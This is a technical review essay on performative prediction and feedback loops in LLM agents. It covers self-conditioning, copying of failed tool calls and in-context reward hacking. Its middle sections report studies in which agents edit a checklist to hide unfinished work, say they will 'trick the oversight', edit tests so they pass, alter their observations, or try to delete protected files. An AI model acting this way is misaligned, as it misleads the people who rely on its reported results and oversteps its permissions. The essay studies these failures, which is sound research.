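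In the alternating example, fitting each new model to all past outcomes instead of only the latest makes the forecasts approach 1/2, which is also the optimum. Reaching the optimum isn't guaranteed in general. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated in a very strong sense on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

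### Adding memory and sequences of actions

The distribution map depends only on the model, so using the same model twice produces the same data. An agent's workspace also depends on what the agent did earlier, since an edited file stays edited. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the map with a transition, d′ = Tr(d; θ), in which the next distribution d′ depends on the current distribution d as well as on the model θ. Its example is loan applicants who learn of a bank's new criteria at different speeds. A stable pair is now a distribution that the model leaves unchanged and a model that best fits that distribution.

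Brown and colleagues require ε(1 + β/γ) < 1 for retraining to converge, where ε limits how strongly the next distribution responds to both the old distribution and the model. In their example, the outcome is a single number d, the prediction is θ, and the loss is squared, so β = γ. The next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ. Retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2, whereas the condition without memory would have allowed any value below 1.

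With ε = 0.6, retraining after every outcome keeps the loop from settling. If the first outcome is 1 and the developer keeps using θ = 1, the next outcomes are 2.2, 2.9, 3.4 and so on, approaching 4. If the developer instead retrains after every outcome, they are 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and so on, growing without limit.

Brown and colleagues prove in general that if ε is below 1, repeatedly using the same model leads to one long-run distribution from any starting point. Otherwise the distribution may "thrash", for example by alternating between two states. Since this result doesn't involve retraining, it is the one that applies most closely to an agent with fixed weights.

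Reinforcement learning studies agents that act in sequences. An action changes the state, but a given action in a given state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state and reward. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets the policy change those probabilities too. For example, pedestrians might behave differently once self-driving cars are on the road.

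Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If a policy picks action a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. A policy that always picks b gets a reward of 1/2 per step and is stable, since both actions have the same reward when θ = 0. A policy with θ = 1/4 averages 1/2 + ε/8, because picking the worse action raises the reward for the better one. That policy isn't stable, since always picking b would be better if those rewards were fixed.

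Mandal and colleagues show that retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a large enough penalty term. The required penalty grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the policy counts rewards. For 100 steps, this factor is 100 million. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long tasks, though smaller penalties may work in practice.

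*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment's rules change gradually instead of all at once. As in the model by Brown and colleagues, the environment then depends on its own past as well as on the current policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the optimal policy, whereas earlier methods found a stable one.

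The result about mixtures carries over only partly to sequences. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more, on average, under the rules that the mixture's policies produce. Local stability weights possible improvements by how often the current policies visit each state. A learning algorithm can reach local stability without any assumption about how the rules respond, but Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls clearly short of global stability. A mixture can be locally stable even when a better policy exists, because the better policy may go through states that the current ones rarely visit, and local stability gives those states almost no weight.

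### What takes the place of retraining

The framework fits agents most directly between training runs. The parameters θ are then the model's weights, D(θ) is the distribution of situations the agent brings about, and retraining is the developer's next update. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao et al., 2025) describes a loop of this kind, in which each update also changes the summaries the model will read. Within one episode the weights stay fixed, and there are two reasonable ways to adapt the framework to this case.

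The context can stand in for the trained parameters. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) treats the agent loop as a form of learning in which the model's behaviour changes because its context grows. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) similarly treats transcripts, memories and summaries as what an agent uses to adapt. On this view, the deployed model is the weights plus the current context, and adding a result to the context takes the place of retraining.

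Alternatively, one can drop retraining and keep Brown and colleagues' transition function, Tr. Let d(t) be the distribution of complete states at step t over many runs of the same task. A complete state includes the context, the workspace, the store and anything outside them that can affect what happens next. One round of the agent loop turns d(t) into d(t+1) = Tr(d(t); θ), with the same θ every time. This describes the loop exactly, and it is a special case that Brown and colleagues mention, in which each model has its own fixed table of transition probabilities.

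| | Between training runs | Episode, with context as part of the model | Episode, with a fixed model and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights | Weights plus current context | Weights |
| Data | Situations in the agent's runs | Results from the workspace | Context, workspace and store together |
| Retraining | The developer's next update | Adding results to the context | None |

### The case for the analogy

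Treating the loop as a whole can reveal a problem that tests of single steps miss. The model with the alternating string of zeros and ones is a simple case. Suppose it slips with probability q at each item, and let p(t) be the chance that item t is wrong. Then:

p(t+1) = q + (1 − 2q) p(t)

Setting p(t+1) equal to p(t) gives a fixed point of 1/2 for any q between 0 and 1. A model that applies its rule correctly 99% of the time therefore ends up right only half the time. Cutting q to 0.1% slows the decline, but accuracy still falls to 1/2.

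Suppose the model can also notice that it is out of step, and recovers with probability r at each item. The fixed point becomes q/(q + r). With q = 0.01 and r = 0.1, about 9% of items are wrong in the long run. Doubling r or halving q reduces this to just under 5%. A test that supplies correct inputs measures q but not r, although the two matter equally here.

Chen and colleagues argue that performative theory doesn't apply to an agent's notes, because the feedback loop runs entirely within one process, but they still analyse the loop's fixed point instead of single predictions.

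The distinction between stable and optimal is also useful. In the invented example of the helper that returns milliseconds, the helper, the retry code, the test and perhaps a note all use milliseconds after step 40. If the agent checks this code for the project's unit of time, milliseconds is the best fit, and any code it writes on that basis will add to the consistency. Seconds, the only correct unit, would have been just as stable in this loose sense.

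More checking of the agent's own code can't tell them apart, just as data from a stable model can't show whether that model is optimal. The agent needs evidence unaffected by its own actions, such as a module the developers wrote. To find out whether a different design would have worked better, it may have to go back to an earlier state and try that design. Mandal's result suggests that small repairs might not be enough because they keep the agent near the states it already visits. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns policies that change the environment's rules.

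### The case against it

The biggest difference is that retraining minimises a loss, while adding text to a context doesn't. Retraining a model on evidence that a tool call failed should make that call less likely. But Gumaan found that agents built on small models were more likely to repeat a failed call when it was in their context. Repeated attempts within one run are therefore not independent draws, and there is no reason to assume that the agent's behaviour has the no-regret property that Farina and Perdomo need.

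A model could have this property in principle. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, a Transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) can imitate the algorithm in context as closely as desired over a fixed number of steps. If the Transformer's action probabilities stay within δ of the algorithm's after every possible history, its expected final score differs from the algorithm's by at most BHδ, where B is the highest possible score and H is the number of steps. But this proves only that suitable weights exist. In the paper's experiments, models trained with different rewards learned different decision rules, so how an agent uses its context depends on its training.

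The convergence theorems of Perdomo and colleagues also require distances and curvature that an episode lacks. Text has no obvious unit of change, and deleting one character can turn a passing test suite into a failing one. This is more like the forecast that jumps between 0 and 1 than the coin. Farina and Perdomo avoid these assumptions, even for data that depend on every earlier model, but they guarantee only that no single model would have done much better on the data that actually arose. That guarantee is weak for a coding agent, because the data would include files the agent had already damaged.

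Brown and colleagues' result about a fixed model holds without retraining, but only if the effect of the starting state fades. Some agent actions have effects that last for the rest of the episode. If one run deletes the only copy of a database and another doesn't, the two can stay different forever even though the weights are identical. Chen and colleagues found something similar in stores of notes, where runs tended to end near one of two extremes. The complete state also never repeats when the transcript keeps growing. Only a coarser measure, such as the share of notes that are wrong, can settle, and that measure alone may not determine what happens next.

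It's also doubtful that an episode needs performative theory. An agent's edits change the workspace, but running a given command in a given workspace still has the same possible results, and ordinary reinforcement learning already covers this. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe basic performative prediction as a special case of reinforcement learning in which each action is the choice of a whole model and the environment has no memory. Applying that special case to an episode would leave out the environment's memory of earlier actions, which causes the problem. The imitation bounds include it, so they are a better guide to how much damage early mistakes can do.

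Finally, episodes are short, and their purpose is to finish a task. At item 50, the alternating string is still well short of its fixed point. The fixed point gives the direction of drift, but a user also needs to know how quickly the agent drifts and whether it will finish the task first. A settled loop isn't necessarily a good sign either, since an agent that runs the same failing command until its time runs out has also settled.

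## When an agent gains by changing its own inputs

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast steering, or making the data easier to predict, with learning, or fitting the data as they are. Suppose a developer replaces a model φ with a model θ, and let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. The new model's performative risk then has two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

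Learning lowers the first term, and steering lowers the bracket. In the coin example, moving from the stable model (θ = 0.133) to the best one (θ = 0.2) raises the first term from 0.2322 to 0.2367, because the new forecasts are too confident for the coin as it stands. A test on the old data would therefore have rejected the better model. But the coin then becomes more lopsided, which subtracts 0.0067 and leaves 0.2300.

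How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how much it can change other people's data, an ability Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power. A firm without this power can gain only by learning from the data as it is. A coding agent with shell access has a great deal of this power over its workspace because it can rewrite the tests it will later use as evidence.

Changing the data can also make it less informative. In the worst case analysed in *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), predictions come true in the sample a model learns from but fail in the wider population. The agent with the millisecond helper was in a similar position, because its own test passed but its program would fail in real use.

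### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call self-induced shift "auto-induced distributional shift", and they were mainly concerned that a learner might come to exploit it. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden.

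A news feed has an incentive to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, because losing them could raise its accuracy. A learner won't discover this incentive if its training never includes the effects of its choices on the audience. A new training method can reveal the incentive to the learner even if the performance measure stays the same.

To find out which methods do this, the researchers built two "unit tests", simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all randomness from the first number on the next step. This raises the expected squared error by a little over 0.25 on the current step and lowers it by the first number's entire variance on the next. A learner that makes such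 predictions to reduce its later error fails the test.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more reward now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. The learner is trained only on immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure here because it means the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs.

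Ordinary learners almost never failed. Failures became common with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Larger populations and more frequent replacement led to more failures.

One cause was the longer time scale. If selection happens every ten steps, earlier cooperation has had time to produce benefits. But learners also failed when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this by the correlation between a learner's current and previous moves. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in a good situation, and selection favors its current move.

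The same effect appeared in Q-learning, without any selection among learners. In this experiment, the Q-learner kept an average reward for each action, and it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This required starting it with an artificial memory of a bad defection; otherwise, it always defected. Still, the result shows that a learner can exploit its effect on its inputs without planning ahead.

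### Swapping environments

The proposed remedy is context swapping, where "context" means a whole environment rather than a model's input text. N learners share N copies of the environment, and every learner moves to the next copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a rival in the selection, so cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage.

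Swapping reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a simulated news feed, the choice of articles changed readers' interests and loyalty. Population-based training made the feed accurate sooner but also changed its audience faster, and swapping didn't noticeably reduce this change. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this environment because its copies diverge, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. Coding agents would have the same problem, since two copies of a project stop being interchangeable after a few different edits.

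*MONA* (2025) proposes to remove the incentive from training instead. Each action earns only an immediate reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how promising the action looks but doesn't depend on what happens later. Training then doesn't directly reward an agent for making its next step easier. This may not be enough, because the Q-learning agent also counted only immediate rewards and still sometimes cooperated.

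### In-context reward hacking

These learners changed their parameters as they went. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt, 2024) describes a similar problem in models with fixed weights. An agent pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its user wants, and sees the results of each attempt in its context. Its later attempts do better on the proxy but cause more harm.

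This can happen in two ways. In output refinement, the agent repeatedly revises its output in response to feedback. In policy refinement, it changes its approach to the task, for instance after an error blocks the obvious one. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an example of each from the 2024 experiments. A GPT-4 agent that revised tweets to get more engagement also made them more toxic, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

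Wan and colleagues reran both kinds of experiment on four models. For policy refinement, they used simulated tools and had GPT-4 judge which actions were unsafe.

| Model | Tweet runs in which toxicity grew | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 33% |

The tweet figures are less dramatic than they look, because toxicity that varied at random would trend upwards in about half of all runs. For GPT-3.5, the number of runs with an upward trend is therefore weak evidence on its own, although a statistical test of the trends did find growth.

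The tool figures also include unsafe behaviour that error feedback didn't cause. In a separate experiment, GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10% of tasks even when no tool returned an error. The rate rose to 32% with up to two errors per task and fell to 8% with up to three, perhaps because the agent gave up. GPT-4's rate fell from 10% without errors to 4% with up to two, so errors didn't make it behave unsafely more often.

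*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by Jane Pan and colleagues (2024), isolates the role of the context more clearly. One model acted as both author and judge, revising 23 college application essays over five rounds, and human annotators scored the essays with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high while the human scores levelled off and then fell in the last round. When a copy of the judge saw each essay without the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human scores.

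The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds, even though one of them then had more text to process. The shared history seems to have made the judge more lenient. The loop made the task easier in this sense, but nothing suggests that GPT-3.5 was trying to influence the judge.

Feedback can also lead a model to strategies it would almost never find in a single attempt. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) used a task in which a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. In 10,000 separate attempts, gpt-4o-mini never did this. When it could see its low reward, reflect and try again within one context, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs, and other models did so in up to 97%. These numbers probably overstate the risk in ordinary work, because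 the task offered no honest way to succeed.

### Newer evidence

Later experiments confirm that feedback can mislead stronger models, but they suggest that much of the problem comes from models trusting feedback that is wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, so that correct programs failed them. The models saw one failing test per turn and could change their program but not the tests. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising their programs than on their first attempt. Claude had kept improving when the tests were correct.

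For most models, 40–70% of the bad revisions were what the paper calls semantic drift. The model typically rejected its earlier reading of the problem and then solved a different problem. Writing the expected answer directly into the program, which looks much more like cheating, was relatively rare.

After reinforcement learning, bad revisions by Qwen3 8B rose from 229 to 855, and those with hard-coded answers rose from 73 to 435. Training had scored programs on correct hidden tests, so hard-coding a wrong answer would have earned no reward, even though the rise looks like a model learning to cheat. The *COBALT* paper attributes the rise to over-reliance on feedback.

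*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to testing steering itself. In one of its grid worlds, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden reward of only 3.41, and the hidden reward measures the real task. Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned 5.01 on both. The prompt explained neither the goal nor the bucket, so GPT-5-mini may have altered its observations without understanding what it was doing.

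Stronger models aren't consistently better or worse. GPT-4's essay scores diverged less from human judgement than GPT-3.5's, but in McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiments, more capable models found the dishonest strategy more often.

### Steering or accidental contamination

Suppose an agent's program fails a test, the agent edits the test, the program then passes, and the agent reports success. The agent may have edited the test because it concluded that the test was wrong, or because a pass would count as success. The commands and the resulting files could be identical in both cases.

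An edit that improves an agent's score may still be accidental. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that an optimiser can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without representing that flaw, because keeping whatever scores well is enough. An agent that works until its tests pass will fix the mistakes they catch and keep the ones they miss, so even its accidental errors will tend to favour the score.

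The model's written reasoning can help show whether it is steering its inputs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) rates that reasoning on whether the model predicts what an evaluator will accept and whether it identifies a way to exploit the evaluator's flaws. In one run by McKee-Reid and colleagues, a fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini wrote that changing its reward function would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score," which is strong evidence of steering. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence against steering, because stated reasoning can be plausible but fabricated, as in the cases of hacking that *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes.

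Good behaviour can be just as misleading. In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about the maximum hidden reward, but Çağatan and Zhao found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

Better evidence comes from changing what the agent gains. In environment swapping, a learner's actions still change the environment, but another learner gets the benefit. With swapping, cooperation in the unit tests nearly disappeared, which indicates that the learners' own benefit had been sustaining it.

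An agent with fixed weights could learn about such a change only from its context. In half of the runs, researchers could tell the agent that untouched copies of the tests will decide its score. Steering should be rarer in those runs, but if the agent edits tests because it believes they are wrong, it should do so about as often as in the other runs. An unchanged rate wouldn't rule out steering, however, because training might have left the agent with a habit of editing tests whatever it is told about the score.

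## Why a model treats its own output as evidence

An agent can make mistakes because its earlier actions changed its inputs, even if it gains nothing from changing them. There are two main explanations for why a model gives too much weight to its own text. The first, from probability theory, is that a model trained to predict experts treats its own earlier actions as evidence, as if an expert had chosen them. The second, a mechanical one, is that models tend to copy text in their context regardless of its meaning.

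### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the error in probability self-delusion and explains it with a puzzle. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

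Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box opened and O what is inside. The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the opened box always contains the prize:

P(A = 1) = P(A = 2) = 1/2

P(O = prize | A) = 1

These are perfect predictions about the expert. Anyone who sees the expert reach for box 1 can be sure the prize is there.

Now the model plays in the expert's place, without knowing Θ. It samples a box from P(A), which gives each box a probability of 1/2, and gets box 1. This choice becomes part of its context, and the learned rule then gives a probability of 1 that box 1 contains the prize, although the correct probability is still 1/2. If the model had sampled box 2, the rule would have given box 2 a probability of 1 instead.

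Θ is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause that determines which box the expert opens and affects what the expert finds there. The expert's choice therefore carries information about Θ. If a coin toss picks the box instead, the model still computes its probabilities as if the choice carried that information, though it no longer does.

### Observing a choice and making one

Causal inference has a notation for this difference. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates it with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Finding the sprinkler running gives someone evidence about the season, and so about the likely rainfall, but turning it on does not. Conditioning, written P(· | d), gives the distribution among cases in which the sprinkler happened to run for a time d. Intervening, written P(· | do(d)), gives the distribution that would result if somebody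 set the time to d. To calculate the second, one drops the term for how the sprinkler's time normally depends on the season and keeps the rest.

In the puzzle, the term to drop is P(a | θ), the expert's rule for choosing a box:

P(θ | a) = P(θ) P(a | θ) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′)

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

Suppose the model has chosen box 1 but not yet looked inside:

| | Conditioning on the choice | Treating it as an intervention |
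|---|---|---|
| Weight of "prize in box 1" | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight of "prize in box 2" | 1/2 × 0 = 0 | 1/2 |
| Probability of finding the prize | 1 | 1/2 |

The correct calculation depends on what causes what. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player chose, the choice would determine Θ and the model's certainty would be justified. Records of A and O would look the same in both cases, so they can't show which calculation is right.

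### How a failure can raise confidence

Opening the box settles the puzzle, although a model that finds a frog is then in a situation that never appeared in its training records. Self-delusion can last much longer when each result is only weak evidence. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed bandit, a game with five options, called arms, that pay out at random. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

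Suppose each arm has a 20% chance of being the best, and an imitator that doesn't know which one is best pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. A bad arm is three times as likely to give nothing as the best arm, so if the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, arm 3's chance of being the best falls to about 8%. But the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. An imitator that conditions on its own choice therefore multiplies the odds by six and divides them by three, which raises arm 3's chance to 33%. Each further failure of arm 3 doubles the odds again, so after five failures the imitator gives it an 89% chance of being the best.

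Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round games for each kind of imitator. With conditioning, one imitator found the best arm, one chose the same bad arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, and one chose another bad arm in 14. With interventions, all three chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds. These six games are only an illustration, but their results are consistent with the calculation.

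### What the writer knew

In ordinary text, Θ is whatever the writer knew but didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may then treat Maxwell's authorship as established and write more text that assumes it.

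Douglas and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind will remove this problem, because the model's predictions are already right for the people who generated the data. They also produced the error in a small transformer trained on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five varied between games, and only the experts knew them.

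The model overestimated the chance that its own guesses would open the lock. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true chances was 1.39. Further training on its own games made its confidence more accurate, reducing the divergence to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Conditioning does no harm if the context already contains everything relevant that the expert knew. Once the model knows where the prize is, its choice of box adds no information about Θ, and both calculations give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues also expect little harm when the observations reveal nearly everything about the task.

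In the invented example of the helper that returns milliseconds, Θ is the project's unit of time. The agent chose milliseconds without knowing Θ, then treated its own helper as evidence of Θ. A clear statement in the context that the project uses seconds would remove the uncertainty. Coding agents often have access to such statements, but an agent can't use one in a file it hasn't opened, just as it can't use information that only a developer remembers.

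Agent transcripts mark which text the model wrote, so a model could learn to discount its own choices as evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train a model to do this with corrections from an expert.

### Copying a call that has just failed

Copying doesn't require hidden information. Gumaan measured it in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using tasks in a simulated office with twelve tools. In each test, Gumaan stopped a task just before a tool call and used a fixed rule to spoil the correct call, for example by dropping an argument. Gumaan then compared the model's probability of writing the spoiled call before and after adding a record of its failure to the context.

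Let C be the context, a the failed call, o the error message, and π(a | C) the probability that the model writes a. The corrective gain is:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + (a, o))

A positive gain means the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as it should. The gain was negative for all six models.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. This splits the change into two terms that add up to −G:

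copying term = log π(a | C + (a, n)) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C + (a, o)) − log π(a | C + (a, n))

The copying term is the effect of having the call in the context at all. The meaning term is the additional effect of an error message, and should be strongly negative if the model uses the error well.

The table gives both terms in nats (natural-log units). It also gives the probability of the failed call when the only alternatives are the correct call and two other wrong ones.

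| Model | Probability before failure | Probability after failure | Copying term | Meaning term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 11.7 | 2.2 |

On average, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and the copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. When the models always wrote the most likely next token, they reproduced the exact failed call in 19% of tests, compared with none before the failure.

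The error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the tool name and the argument. In a separate program-repair test with three of the models and real Python errors, the message made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large as this effect.

Cutting the error message to a bare category had no measurable effect, nor did adding a hint about the right argument. Quoting the failed call in the message made the model more likely to repeat it, and a second failure of the same call raised its log-probability by another 3.3 nats.

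Recording a failed call in the context raised the log-probability of the correct call by 4.3 nats on average, but it raised that of the failed call by 17.4, so the advantage shifted towards the mistake. The effect was also fairly specific to the failed call, whose log-probability was 13.7 nats lower when the context recorded the failure of a different wrong call instead of its own.

### Repetition and induction heads

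Gumaan relates these results to two earlier findings. In 2022 Jin Xu and colleagues showed that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a language model is to write it again. In the same year Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, a type of attention head, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next.

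If a failed call is in the context and the model begins a new call to the same tool, an induction head can match the new call's opening to the old one and make the tokens that came next in the old call more likely. Each copied token then extends the match. This fits Gumaan's finding that the failure record multiplied the odds of each token of the call by about 2.8. But Gumaan measured only output probabilities, so the role of induction heads in these failures is an inference. Networks also contain heads that suppress copying.

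### What the two explanations predict

Repetition alone can't distinguish copying from self-delusion, because the bandit calculation also predicts it. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek played 100 rounds with two options that gave rewards equally often. They almost always started with the option labelled X, and early rewards then made them more likely to stay with their choice. Copying or self-delusion could explain this, and so could a simple preference for whichever option had just given a reward.

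Rewording the record is a better test, because copying depends on the exact text, while a deluded model should draw the same conclusion from a paraphrase. When Gumaan replaced the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong, 76% of the effect disappeared, which favours copying. Self-delusion should also fade once the context contains the relevant facts, but Gumaan's models became more likely to repeat the call even though their context included the goal, the tool descriptions and the error message.

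Self-delusion explains mistakes that spread into new text better than copying does. In the milliseconds example, the retry code applies a false conclusion about the project to a different problem rather than repeating the text of `elapsed`. An induction head could reproduce a variable name or a line of the helper, but that wouldn't explain why the agent compares the helper's result with a timeout in seconds. An agent that keeps running the same failing command is a more likely case of copying.

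The explanations also differ on whether larger models should show a smaller effect. Even a model that predicts its training data perfectly can treat its own output as evidence, so greater size alone shouldn't prevent the error. Copying, by contrast, may weaken as models grow. Within each model family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, larger models showed a smaller effect, mainly because the copying term shrank.

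In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a sharper difference among Google's Gemma 2 models. They gave the models histories of a ten-armed bandit in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its rewards were poor, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. The larger model still explored too little, but because it mostly chose whichever action had given the best rewards so far.

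### Evidence from larger models

Gumaan didn't test whether copying still outweighs error messages in frontier models. A line fitted to the six small models predicts that the gain would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters. That estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

Seeing a record of its own earlier action can also make a model less likely to repeat it, at least for tool calls that had returned a result. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 300 histories from tool-use tasks, either keeping or deleting the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

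Another test used points at which the agent had started repeating a call. Before the call had run, the model chose it 73.7% of the time. A note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it left the rate at 73.9%. The rate fell to 29.0% when the call's result was also stated, and to 16.5% with the full record of the completed call. Mentioning the call had no visible effect by itself, so this model was responding to what the record meant.

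The success of these calls doesn't alone explain the difference from Gumaan's results, because Gumaan's small models also became more likely to repeat a call when a substituted message reported that it had succeeded. But the spoiled calls in those tests were very unlikely beforehand, whereas Qwen3-8B was repeating calls it had chosen itself. Copying can greatly raise a tiny probability but has less room to raise one that is already 74%. The models also differ in size and training, so the two experiments don't show at what point copying stops being dominant.

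More capable models still get stuck in loops. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated a call and got the same result in 21.3% of tasks, even with its full history in context. Among tasks long enough for the harness to compact the context, the rate was 33.1% with the full history and 61.9% with summaries. Copying is unlikely to have caused that increase, since the summaries replaced the text the model could have copied, but it might cause some of the loops with the full history.

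*OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found 13 in which the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. Gumaan's results would predict this behaviour, but other causes are possible. In a mechanical puzzle in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a failed move left the puzzle unchanged, so the agent saw the same state again and had nothing new to prompt a different move. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that newer models have overcome many older repetition problems, but that reasoning models can also loop because they avoid a harder, correct action.

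Gumaan's test could help separate these causes because it measures how much of the repetition comes from the copied text. The test takes only a few hundred evaluations per model, but it requires the model's probabilities for whole calls.

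## How much past errors in the transcript lower later accuracy

Gumaan's test measured how one failed call affects the next. Over a long task, many errors accumulate in the transcript, and their effect is hard to separate from that of length and difficulty. Researchers therefore write the transcript themselves, keeping its length fixed while varying the share of wrong answers, and measure accuracy at a later turn.

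### Separating errors from length

Let A(t, e) be a model's accuracy at turn t when a share e of its earlier answers is wrong. A history with e = 0 is a healed history. The total loss since turn 1, where accuracy was A(1), then has two parts:

A(1) − A(t, e) = [A(1) − A(t, 0)] + [A(t, 0) − A(t, e)]

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to length, because the model reads a long context that contains no errors. The second is the accuracy lost to self-conditioning. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 98% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after an error-free history, and 60% at turn 100 after a history that is half wrong. Length then lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the errors lower it by another 30.

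Sinha and colleagues measure accuracy relative to the model's own previous answer, so an old mistake that merely carries over doesn't count as self-conditioning.

### The running-sum experiment

The model's task is to keep a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. Each turn gives one word, and the model adds that word's value to the total and replies with the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

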